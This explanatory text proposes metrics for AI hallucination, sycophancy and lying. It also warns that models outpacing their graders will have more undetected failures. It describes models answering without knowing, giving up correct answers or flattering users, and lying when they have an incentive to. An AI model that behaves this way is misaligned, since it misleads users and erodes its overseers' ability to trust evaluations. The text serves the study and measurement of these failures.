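The most useful measure of hallucination is how often a model answers a question when it doesn't know the answer, calculated as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this rate, as the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show. The rate is most informative for rare facts and languages with little training text, because models will continue to lack knowledge there. Forecasts also depend on whether developers reward abstention, since changing the reward could shift the rate substantially within one release.

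The rate at which a model abandons its answers isn't enough to measure sycophancy, because a model can lower it by ignoring every objection. A better measure is the share of its mistakes that a model corrects under valid objections, minus the share of its right answers that it gives up under false ones. A stubborn model that corrects 20% of its mistakes and gives up 10% of its right answers scores 10 points. One that corrects 90% and gives up 30% scores 60, and is much better at telling valid objections from false ones. Researchers should measure this after one turn and again after twenty. Praise needs its own measure, such as how much a model's opinion of a poem changes when the user says they love it. Both kinds of sycophancy depend on how the model is trained, so a forecaster learns more from what the developer currently rewards than from a trend line through old models.

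To track lying across models, researchers should compare how often a model with an incentive to lie and the same model without one contradict beliefs they have verified it holds. If a test records lies in 30% of cases with an incentive and 5% of cases without one, the incentive accounts for 25 percentage points. If planted lies show that the test catches only half of all lies, the corrected figure is 50 points. A forecast should also compare how fast models are getting better at long, complicated tasks with how fast graders are getting better at checking them. If models improve faster, they will have more undetected failures, and a low score on a lie test will be weaker evidence of honesty with each release.
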